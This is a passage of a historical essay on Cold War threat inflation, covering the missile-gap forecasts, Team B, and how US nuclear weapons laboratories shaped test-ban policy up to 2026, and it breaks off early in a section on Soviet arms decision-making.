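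President Eisenhower asked a committee under Rowan Gaither for a second opinion on early warning and protecting civilians from a Soviet attack. The committee finished its secret report on November 7, 1957, a month after Sputnik, and warned that American bombers were vulnerable on the ground. The journalist Chalmers Roberts soon published the gist under the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Greg Thielmann cites the headline in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

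The Air Force accepted the Gaither report's recommendations selectively. Its generals agreed to spread the bombers over more bases and keep some of them in the air, which wore out the aircraft faster and meant replacing them sooner. They resisted putting the bombers in hardened shelters, arguing that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and might not protect the aircraft from radiation. Kaplan thinks the real reason was that shelters would have weakened the case for the other measures. The cost objection was reasonable, but the generals applied it only to the measure that didn't bring them more aircraft or flying.

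In the summer of 1958, Thomas Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington that CIA staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from their own director, Allen Dulles. Lanphier worked for Convair, which built the American Atlas ICBM, and had once been Symington's assistant. Symington, a Democrat and former secretary of the Air Force, hoped to run for president. He took Lanphier to see Dulles, whose staff knew of only six Soviet ICBM tests. A committee under an Air Force colonel looked for more and found none. It guessed that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

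Lanphier then pointed out that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use, so a country that had run only six tests could not have 100 missiles in place by 1959 or 1960. Over the next months Dulles and his staff concluded that the tests were real and the forecast was wrong. Lanphier, who had a contract at stake, had helped expose the error, though he had meant to show the opposite.

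Few people outside the government could follow this argument. Senators did not know about the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union or how much the agencies disagreed, and most Democratic senators heard only the Air Force's figures. After 1958 the CIA also stopped sending the estimates to contractors, so strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research organization sponsored by the Air Force, mostly saw Air Force numbers. They thought they were being cautious when they studied a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles, because they didn't know that some agencies expected about 50.

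In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates now described what the Soviet Union would probably build, rather than what it could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the standard had changed. That October John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said that the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war". He had received intelligence briefings during the campaign, but Day points out in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof that there was no missile gap came only from a satellite mission in late 1961.

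Soviet leaders encouraged the belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

### The forecasts against the count

Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts whose internal history Bird and Bird also reprint, compared some of the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. The figures for August 1960 are in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*. Where the CIA gave no separate figure, the table uses the joint text. The Army and Navy figures from February 1960 count missiles, and all the others count launchers.

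| Forecast made | For | Air Force | CIA or joint text | Army and Navy | Found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | mid-1962 | 385 | 250–350 | 125 | 38 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 640 | 350–450 | 200 | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 700 | 400 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | at least 120 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | mid-1962 | 300 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

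The order of the forecasts matches the agencies' budget interests. The Air Force, which wanted several thousand ICBMs of its own, always gave the highest number. The Army and Navy, which would lose money to the Air Force, gave the lowest, and the CIA came in between. But nearly all the forecasts were too high. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 was nearly eight times the true number, the CIA's was more than four times, and the Army and Navy's was more than twice. Budget interests can explain why the services' forecasts differed, but not why the Army and Navy also guessed too high when they would have gained from a low forecast.

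The State Department is a useful comparison because it did not buy missiles. In June 1961 its intelligence chief forecast 200 to 450 launchers by mid-1963, which was higher than the forecast in the joint text. The Army and Navy's better record does not prove that they had better analysts. Kaplan reports that the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, even after it had tested one. His missile estimate may have been close because he underrated Soviet engineers.

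A stronger sign of threat inflation is a forecast that rises as the evidence for it weakens. In spring 1960 a working group of the intelligence agencies examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have based ICBMs, including sites from a list the Air Force had been slow to share. It confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Air Force then raised its forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1963 from 640 to 700.

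Air Force analysts answered that U-2 aircraft had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, gave briefings on missiles that he believed the Soviets had hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. By this reasoning, a photograph that showed no missiles could be taken as a sign of good concealment. Nobody could refute the claim that missiles were hidden until someone had photographed the rest of the country.

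### The satellite photographs and the Minuteman force

In August 1960 the first successful satellite in the CORONA program returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year analysts checked the suspected sites and found that most had no missiles. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. On September 21 the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow much in the coming months. The Air Force still dissented and predicted a faster buildup.

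The main mistake was an honest one. American analysts saw the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed a large deployment would follow. But the SS-6 was huge and crews could not keep it fueled for long, so Soviet leaders built few launchers for it and waited for a better missile. Thielmann notes that the United States had at least as many deployed ICBMs as the Soviet Union throughout the supposed gap.

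The United States still deployed 1,000 solid-fuel Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Momentum was part of the reason. After Sputnik the government had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defense. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later argued that the country had built its force to counter the Soviet arsenal it expected rather than the actual one. This fits the early orders, but he settled on 1,000 only after satellites had shown how few missiles the Soviet Union had. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), explains the final number mainly as a bargain with the Air Force and its supporters in Congress, who wanted many more. If Ball is right, the Air Force's stake affected the size of the American force even after its forecast had proved wrong.

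### Eisenhower's resistance and his warning

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap from early on. When the claim began to spread in 1958, he told his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the earlier bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the bomber forecast had relied on a factory the Soviet Union never built and on guesses about production rates. After that, Eisenhower felt safe resisting the missile gap claim, but he couldn't share his best evidence because it came from the secret U-2 flights.

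*Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024) finds that claims of a missile gap forced Eisenhower to approve a larger defense budget than he thought necessary. His science adviser, James Killian, remembered him growing angry at aerospace magazines whose articles and advertisements promoted ever bigger weapons against an ever bigger Soviet threat. According to an aide, Eisenhower had already told the Joint Chiefs of Staff in December 1954 that if military and industrial leaders ever teamed up, they could "dictate the whole country".

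In his farewell address of January 17, 1961, which the National Archives reproduces in *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, Eisenhower said that a large, permanent arms industry was new to Americans. He called it necessary but warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". His speechwriter Malcolm Moos had added "whether sought or unsought" so that nobody would take the warning as an accusation of a plot. Eisenhower also warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". He left Congress out of the speech, but in his memoirs he described how each community with a base or a weapons factory presses its representatives to keep that base or factory at full strength.

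Critics have called the speech hypocritical, because the nuclear stockpile grew enormously while he was president. He had chosen a large, lasting military establishment and wanted to hold it at a level the country could afford. His record partly supports Krasner's view of presidential power, since he refused much of what the services asked for. But he still partly gave way, even though he had more military prestige than any of his successors and had seen the secret photographs.

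### Forecasts that were too low

The missile gap convinced many people that American officials always overestimate Soviet forces. Albert Wohlstetter tested this belief in 1974. He had been one of the RAND strategists who warned in the late 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable, and he had relied on the Air Force's high estimates. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* compares 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, taken from the defense secretary's annual statements between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union had by 1972.

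Each prediction was a range. The bottom of the range never exceeded the true number, the middle exceeded it in 2 of 51 cases, and the top exceeded it in 9. For ICBMs, the middle averaged 67 percent of the true number. The predictions were even less accurate for launchers that the Soviet Union had not yet begun when the secretary made his prediction. The number of these ICBM launchers it added averaged three times what he had forecast.

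Wohlstetter attributes the underestimates partly to officials who overcorrected after the missile gap embarrassed them. He also says that many Americans thought a few hundred missiles were enough to deter an attack, and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964 and 1965, when McNamara said he saw no sign that it was trying to match the American force. By October 1967 it had 720. Wohlstetter adds that even during the missile gap, American analysts had badly underestimated the shorter-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe.

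This evidence refutes the claim that American officials *always* overestimate, but it counts less against the claim that agencies exaggerate when they have something to gain. Wohlstetter used the forecasts of Secretary McNamara, who spent much of the 1960s trying to hold down the services' demands for missiles and missile defenses and so had a reason to prefer low numbers. Wohlstetter would reply that McNamara had assured Congress that the top of his range was higher than anything in the intelligence estimates. If so, the agencies' estimates were also too low.

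Another answer is that the errors in the 51 predictions are connected. The secretary made forecasts every year on much the same assumption, that the Soviet Union would stop short of the American total, and this one wrong assumption could produce most of the errors. Wohlstetter also counted only launchers and bombers, which left out the missiles' accuracy and what Soviet leaders meant to do with them.

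The Air Force's old forecasts look different in light of his figures. In June 1961 it predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. The Soviet Union had only about 340 in October 1966, but it reached roughly 1,500 in the early 1970s. The Air Force was wrong about the date, but it was closer than its critics to the eventual size of the force.

### Team B

In August 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, told President Gerald Ford that the estimates were underrating Soviet progress and that it wanted outsiders to review the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), Bush's representatives arranged the exercise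 and members of the board took an active part in choosing the participants. Two of the three outside panels dealt with technical questions. The third, on Soviet objectives, became famous as Team B.

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel. Its other members included two retired generals and a RAND analyst, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior defense official. The panel's report for the CIA, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledged that the organizers had deliberately picked people who took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. George Keegan, by then a major general, was one of the experts who briefed the panel.

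The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted strategic superiority, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might present their greatest short-term threat between 1980 and 1983. It accused the agencies of relying too much on photographs and intercepted signals, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It also thought the drafters of the estimates sometimes played down the Soviet buildup because they knew what was at stake in the arms talks, and some members also blamed civilian analysts' rivalry with military intelligence. Both explanations reverse the usual charge, which is that agencies exaggerate threats out of self-interest.

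Much of this proved wrong. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of Soviet policy quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, judged after reading the declassified record that "virtually all" of the panel's criticisms were mistaken. The panel had described the Soviet economy as large and growing when it was close to stagnation. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. Pavel Podvig, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *the soviet missile threat* (2008), later studied Soviet documents and concluded that the buildup came mainly from "the inertia of the military industrial complex" and the lack of any means to restrain it. He doesn't regard the Soviet programs as harmless, but if he is right, Team B mistook the momentum of Soviet weapons makers for a plan to win a nuclear war.

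The panel had better grounds for its complaint about past forecasts, which had been too low. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of members for this reason, writing that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. The Senate committee agreed that outside review was legitimate and praised the two technical panels, but found that the makeup of Team B had "predetermined" the result. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some of the faults Team B described still affect American assessments.

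Somebody leaked the panel's conclusions, which appeared in the *New York Times* by December 26, 1976. Nitze helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, according to Powerbase's *Team B*, and became a leading opponent of the SALT II treaty. Carter administration officials paid little attention to the panel's report, but its claims spread. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that they had gone "from heresy to respectability".

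It is much harder to show that Team B changed what happened to SALT II. Carter withdrew the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the senators whose votes he needed had other reasons to ask for more military spending. The treaty's supporters could use the same alarm, as Les Aspin did when he argued that without an agreement the United States would be "entering a race in which we are already behind". Team B is also not a very good example of an agency protecting its budget, since most of its members were academics or retired officials. They seem to have believed what they wrote, and the people who chose them knew roughly what they would write.

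### Interest and uncertainty

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency had its reputation to protect, but the dates partly support its conclusion, since alarm over Sputnik was real and widespread before most of the leaks. Gresham's *The Missile Gap* (2015) similarly finds that public concern came first and that groups with something to gain used it afterward.

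The Air Force's interest is the best explanation for its place at the top of every forecast and for the increase in August 1960. The Air Force could hold that position only while most of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. In August 1960 the highest and lowest forecasts for mid-1963 were 500 launchers apart. Thirteen months later every agency except the Air Force accepted that the current Soviet force had no more than 25. Better evidence from a program the Air Force did not control produced this agreement after years of argument between the services had failed to.

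Photographs could not show what Soviet leaders intended, so Team B could still make its case 15 years after analysts had begun counting missiles from satellite images. Wohlstetter's figures also suggest that removing the military's influence would not by itself have made the forecasts accurate, because the defense secretary who resisted the services forecast too few Soviet missiles for most of a decade.

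## Nuclear weapons laboratories and the test ban

Three laboratories design American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, which has sites near both, designs the electronics that control them. During the Cold War, designers exploded new warheads to check that they worked, so a ban on testing threatened the central work of Los Alamos and Livermore. Presidents also relied on the laboratories for advice on whether the country could do without tests. The laboratories therefore had something to lose each time they advised on a ban, in the late 1950s, in 1978, and in the 1990s, including 1999.

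### Teller, hidden tests and the treaty of 1963

Edward Teller, a physicist who helped found Livermore and directed it from 1958 to 1960, was the best-known opponent of a test ban. In June 1957 he and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs, which would produce little radioactive fallout, then the public's main objection to testing. *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, part of the source notes to Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, records that Eisenhower suggested sharing the clean bomb with "the other fellow", meaning the Soviet Union. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president this was a bad idea. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was skeptical of the scientists and urged Eisenhower not to change his mind about a ban. In the fall of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing.

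The argument then turned to cheating. Experts from both blocs had agreed in Geneva that summer that a network of about 170 land stations could detect underground explosions down to about five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Early in 1959 Albert Latter, a RAND physicist who worked closely with Teller, calculated that a country could hide much larger tests by exploding the device in a huge underground cavity. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the American weapons program, a bomb in a large chamber sends far less of its shock wave to distant sensors than one packed tightly against rock, an effect called decoupling (NNSA 2026).

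Latter's theory predicted that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, which would make a 30-kiloton explosion look like one of 100 tons. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favored a ban, checked the theory, found it sound and presented it to Soviet scientists in Geneva. He later wrote that this had embarrassed him because it implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale. A small American test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. The effect is real, but the cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, and a cheater would have to dig it without being noticed.

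Latter's work raised the standard of proof that a ban had to meet. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. Teller and his allies were only partly responsible for the deadlock, since Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal if no radioactive debris left the country.

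The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty depend on four safeguards:

1. an aggressive, continuing program of underground tests
2. modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
3. readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere quickly
4. better means of detecting foreign tests

President Kennedy accepted the safeguards in writing, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Teller testified against it, but Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, testified in favor, so the laboratories did not act as a bloc. The treaty did them little harm, since the United States carried out more than 700 tests after it, and CBS News puts the overall total at 1,054. The third safeguard had a military purpose, because the Soviet Union had ended the earlier moratorium in 1961 with a large series of atmospheric tests that American planners had not been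 ready to match.

### Two directors and President Carter

President Jimmy Carter wanted to end underground tests too, and began talks with Britain and the Soviet Union in 1977. Declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* show that officials valued a ban mainly as a way to discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. In July 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and the head of the arms control agency, Paul Warnke, were still pressing Carter to pursue one.

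A few weeks earlier, in June, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger had brought Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore to see President Carter. They told him that they could not vouch for the stockpile indefinitely if testing stopped. Agnew later said that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind.

Carter did retreat from the permanent ban he had sought. In 1978 he cut the proposed term to five years and then to three, and the talks ended in 1980 without a treaty. But Agnew was a participant judging his own influence. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* lists other causes, including doubts that the Senate would approve both a test ban and the SALT II treaty, and vigorous lobbying by opponents of limits on the military. Carter also had to keep the Joint Chiefs' support for SALT II. The directors probably strengthened an already strong case for retreating.

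Kincade also noticed that the debate had shifted from whether the United States could detect Soviet tests to whether American weapons would stay reliable. Suspicion is reasonable when an agency gives a new reason for the same conclusion, but seismology had improved since 1959 and reliability was a real question. In August 1978 Bradbury, who had retired, wrote to Carter with Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and the physicist Richard Garwin. They said that the laboratories could maintain the weapons without nuclear tests by inspecting them and remaking worn parts to the original design. Bradbury and Mark had spent their careers at Los Alamos but no longer had a program there to protect.

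### The directors' technical case

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. Chemical explosive crushes a hollow shell of plutonium, called the pit, until a chain reaction begins. Hydrogen gas inside the pit then fuses and releases neutrons that speed up the reaction, a process called boosting. The energy from this first stage, the primary, ignites a more powerful second stage. If the primary releases slightly too little energy, the second stage may not ignite, and most of the warhead's power is lost.

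The laboratories argued that American warheads had little room for such a shortfall, because designers had made them as light as possible for their power. Plutonium and explosives age, suppliers stop making old materials, and each small substitution makes a warhead less like the version designers tested. Livermore told Congress in 1987 that about a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to find or fix a problem. Engineers had sometimes discovered the fault only because they ran a test for another reason. The directors believed computer models could not replace testing, because designers had adjusted the models to match past tests, and the models might fail on a problem nobody had seen before. Scientists who had never tested a weapon would also have no way to check their judgment.

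Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore designer, answered in reports for Congress that most of the faults were in weapons the laboratories had tested too little before deploying them. He took this history as evidence that deploying new designs untested was dangerous, and argued that a country under a test ban could avoid that danger by keeping its old designs.

The laboratories later expressed the problem as a ratio, *M*/*U*. *M* is the margin, the amount by which the primary's expected energy exceeds the minimum needed to ignite the second stage, and *U* is the uncertainty in those figures. Designers want the ratio comfortably above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a primary should produce 10 units of energy, the second stage needs 7 and the uncertainty is 2. The ratio is then 3/2. If aging raises the uncertainty to 3, the ratio falls to 1. A test could reduce the uncertainty, but engineers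 can also raise the margin. If the primary is expected to produce 11 units instead, the margin becomes 4 and the ratio rises to 4/3. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that the laboratories eventually raised the margin by putting more boost gas into the pit.

### The bargain of the 1990s

In 1988, American laboratory staff measured a Soviet nuclear test on site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The Soviet Union stopped testing after October 1990, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a moratorium a year later. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law suspending American tests for nine months, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly. The law allowed up to 15 more tests for specific safety and reliability problems, and required an end to testing after September 1996 unless another country tested.

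In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. Livermore wanted six, Los Alamos six, and the other three were for Britain. O'Leary had no background in nuclear weapons and asked for outside advice. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing, attended the meeting where the laboratories presented their case, as did Kidder, at von Hippel's suggestion. Both doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. The only new safety feature in the proposal was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had refused because it would add weight. The laboratories also seemed to have no specific concern about any weapon's reliability.

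Sidney Drell, a physicist who had long advised the government, supported the tests because he thought they would secure the directors' backing, which a test ban treaty would need to get through the Senate. O'Leary was still not convinced. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, the director of Sandia, then told her in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they got "as much funding for not testing" as they had been getting for testing.

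The remark is unusually direct evidence of a side payment, but it comes from an opponent's memory a quarter of a century later, and von Hippel gives only its gist. His account also shows why the directors might have bargained. The president and large majorities in both houses of Congress favored a test ban, so an appeal over O'Leary's head would have been hard to win. The secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still argued for the tests, but Clinton sided with O'Leary and extended the moratorium on July 3, 1993.

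Victor Reis, who moved from the Pentagon to run the weapons program, and the laboratories' leaders then worked out Stockpile Stewardship, a program to maintain the weapons through computation and experiments without nuclear tests. A White House official held the budget office to a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program, about $8 billion in 2025 prices, with instructions to give the laboratories great freedom in spending it. The directors thus gained autonomy as well as money. Each also named the facilities that his laboratory would need in order to support a ban:

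| Laboratory | Facility it asked for | What the facility does |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore | National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | 192 lasers crush tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel |
| Los Alamos | Dual Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility | X-ray machines film an implosion from two angles |
| Sandia | Microsystems complex | Engineers develop small electronic and mechanical parts |

The treaty's terms were still open, and the Pentagon wanted it to permit tests of up to 500 tons. In 1995, Drell led a study of the question by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, with a team that included experienced weapon designers. The group expressed high confidence in the stockpile and found little value in explosions too small to start the boosting reaction. Tests of 500 tons could reveal more, but would help with aging weapons only if the country continued them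 indefinitely. On August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield ban, which prohibits explosions of any size, and cited assurances from the laboratory directors.

Clinton added six safeguards, several of them similar to those of 1963. They included the stewardship program, strong laboratories and the ability to resume tests. Under the last of the six, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy told him that they could no longer certify an essential type of weapon. To support this judgment, Clinton ordered a yearly certification of the stockpile that would give heavy weight to the laboratory directors' advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Congress later made an annual assessment by the three directors and the head of US Strategic Command a legal requirement.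 An interview with the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, published by the laboratory, lists the four subjects of the annual letter: the state of the stockpile, any need for tests, the adequacy of the scientific tools, and readiness to test again.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996. The weapons budget had stopped declining in 1995, when Stockpile Stewardship began. Von Hippel found that by 2019 spending was well above Cold War levels after inflation, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 percent. Some members of the Clinton administration had considered Livermore redundant after the Cold War, and he thinks its laser facility kept it open.

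In November 2025, Senator Markey's office (2025) put the cost of Stockpile Stewardship at $25 billion a year, close to what the government requested for all NNSA weapons work in fiscal 2026. Much of that money goes to factories and replacement warheads, so the figure overstates the cost of the test moratorium. Von Hippel blames part of the growth in spending on poor management at NNSA and perhaps on the companies that run the laboratories for profit.

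### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but the Foreign Relations Committee did not act on it for two years. On October 1, 1999, Senate leaders agreed to bring it to the floor a week later (Heritage Foundation, *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament*, 1999). The three directors testified on October 7.

The laboratory directors' testimony was useful to both sides. Browne (1999), the director of Los Alamos, told senators in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* that the safety and reliability of the weapons "cannot be taken for granted". Robinson (1999), speaking for Sandia in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson*, was the most critical of the treaty, objecting that the United States would obey a zero-yield ban strictly while other countries might run tests too small to detect. According to USIA (1999),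 the government's overseas information service, all three directors were cautiously optimistic about stewardship but worried about losing experienced scientists to retirement. The same account puts spending on the program since 1992 at $28 billion, or about $4 billion a year.

The next day the Energy Department released a clarification. In *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors*, Robinson, Browne and Tarter (1999) said they had consistently held that the stockpile "remains safe and reliable today". They could not guarantee that it would remain so forever without tests, but they were confident that a fully supported stewardship program could maintain it, and if they proved wrong, the president could withdraw from the treaty. This was a reasonable technical judgment, since many of the new facilities were unfinished. But a senator who wanted to vote against the treaty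 could take it to mean that the program was unproven.

Robert Barker, a former weapon designer who had advised three secretaries of defense, made the opponents' case at the same hearing. He warned against depending on stewardship alone (Barker, 1999, *Statement by Dr. Robert B. Barker*). On October 13 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor, short of the 67 needed, and 51 against.

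Stronger support from the directors would probably not have won another 19 votes. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly collected promises to vote no before the hearings began, and the Republican leader, Trent Lott, kept the debate short. The opponents also doubted that anyone could verify the ban or that it would stop other countries from building weapons. The senators who voted no included Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, where two of the laboratories were located. He had done as much as anyone in Congress to fund Stockpile Stewardship.

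### The dispute since October 2025

On October 30, 2025, President Donald Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Goodman and Mallin's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?* notes that the laboratory directors had completed that year's certification on September 22. Senators Rosen of Nevada, which has the test site, and Heinrich of New Mexico, which has two of the laboratories, wrote that the directors had again found no need for explosive tests (Rosen and Heinrich 2025).

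Former laboratory leaders objected publicly. Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos, wrote in *Nuclear Weapons Testing* a few days after the announcement that none of the directors' annual letters had called for a return to testing. Jill Hruby, who had run Sandia and then NNSA, said that very small tests would yield some information but that stewardship did not need them. The National Institute for Public Policy quoted another former director's warning of a new arms race.

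The current directors have said less about it in public. Wilden's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key* reports that at a conference in January 2026 they talked mainly about cutting the regulations that slow their construction projects. Bob Webster, who heads weapons work at Los Alamos, added that the United States has to be "sensitive to how the rest of the world will react" as it modernizes its arsenal. Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, said there that his agency was now focused on producing weapons and no longer only a scientific steward.

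Political appointees have left the decision on testing to the president. Before his confirmation, Williams told senators that he "would not advise testing", according to the American Institute of Physics. In January he said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with Trump on the question (Salem 2026, *NNSA's Williams*). Soon after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would be "noncritical explosions", which set off no chain reaction. In May he saw no need for explosive tests, but he and Williams acknowledged that the president could order them for other reasons, according to Exchange Monitor's *Wright* (2026).

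Most of those reasons concern Russia and China. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) quotes DiNanno's explanation that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that had broken their own moratoria. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that both countries deny testing. DiNanno told the Senate in March that the government had not decided what a testing program would look like, and he did not rule out full underground explosions (Landay and Lewis, 2026, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*).

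The main American accusation is that China exploded a device in a large chamber at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, the method Latter described in 1959. Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, says in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the data from international monitoring stations are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections, the treaty's best tool for verification, might settle the matter, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. That requires ratification by the United States and eight other countries, and the Senate's doubts about verification helped to prevent American ratification.

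On September 30, 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of muffled nuclear tests. A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that the Trump administration wanted the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites. The United States had not resumed nuclear explosions by early October.

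### What the money bought

The payment may have turned the laboratory directors from opponents of a test moratorium into supporters. In 1978 and 1993 they wanted to keep testing. Since 1996 they have certified the stockpile every year without asking for a nuclear explosion, even in years such as 2025 when the president might have welcomed the request. This suggests they were not just waiting for a friendlier president.

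But the laboratory directors' interests had changed by then. A director who asked for tests today would be admitting that a program costing many billions of dollars had failed at its main purpose. A former Argonne National Laboratory official quoted by AIP also says that the government has lost some of the expertise needed for testing. The directors' assurances since 1996 deserve the same caution as their warnings in 1978, because both protected the work their laboratories were doing at the time.

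New evidence could also have persuaded them, since the money paid for computers and experiments that answered some of their technical objections. We therefore can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of what scientists learned. Robert Peurifoy, a retired Sandia vice president, called the laser facility worthless for maintaining the stockpile. If he was right, its funding was close to a pure payment to Livermore. Its defenders answer that it produces temperatures and pressures found almost nowhere else outside a nuclear explosion. In December 2022, an experiment there released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

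On the other reading, the government bought the laboratories' consent and still failed to get the treaty ratified. The money did not depend on the Senate's vote. It began years before the vote and continued after the treaty failed, so the laboratories had little to gain from ratification and some reason to keep the option of testing open. Clinton also paid the laboratories, but the votes he lacked were those of Republican senators, most of whom had other objections.

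Both readings are largely right, because ending the tests and ratifying the treaty required the consent of different people. A president could continue the moratorium by himself as long as the directors kept certifying the weapons, and presidents of both parties have done so for more than 30 years. The treaty would have made it harder for a later president to resume testing.

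## Biopreparat and the Soviet weapons complex

Soviet weapons agencies bargained in secret with a small circle of officials, many of whom ran or supplied the programs under discussion, whereas American weapons laboratories bargained over the test ban with presidents, budget officials and senators, often in public. Soviet legislators could not hold up a treaty to get the army a new missile, but the agencies could shape the Soviet position before talks began. They could also continue forbidden work after their leaders had signed, as the officers and scientists who made biological weapons did for about 20 years.

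### How Moscow made arms decisions

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, made the final decisions on weapons. The General Staff, the armed forces' central planning body, advised it on what the country needed and how dangerous its enemies were. According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw every stage, from building the factory to delivering the weapon. Nine defense ministries ran the design bureaus and plants.

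Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, left most of this to the military. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a senior General Staff planner who remembered Brezhnev trembling when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Military intelligence gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American forces. The generals passed these on to the Politburo and got money for the weapons they and the arms industry wanted.

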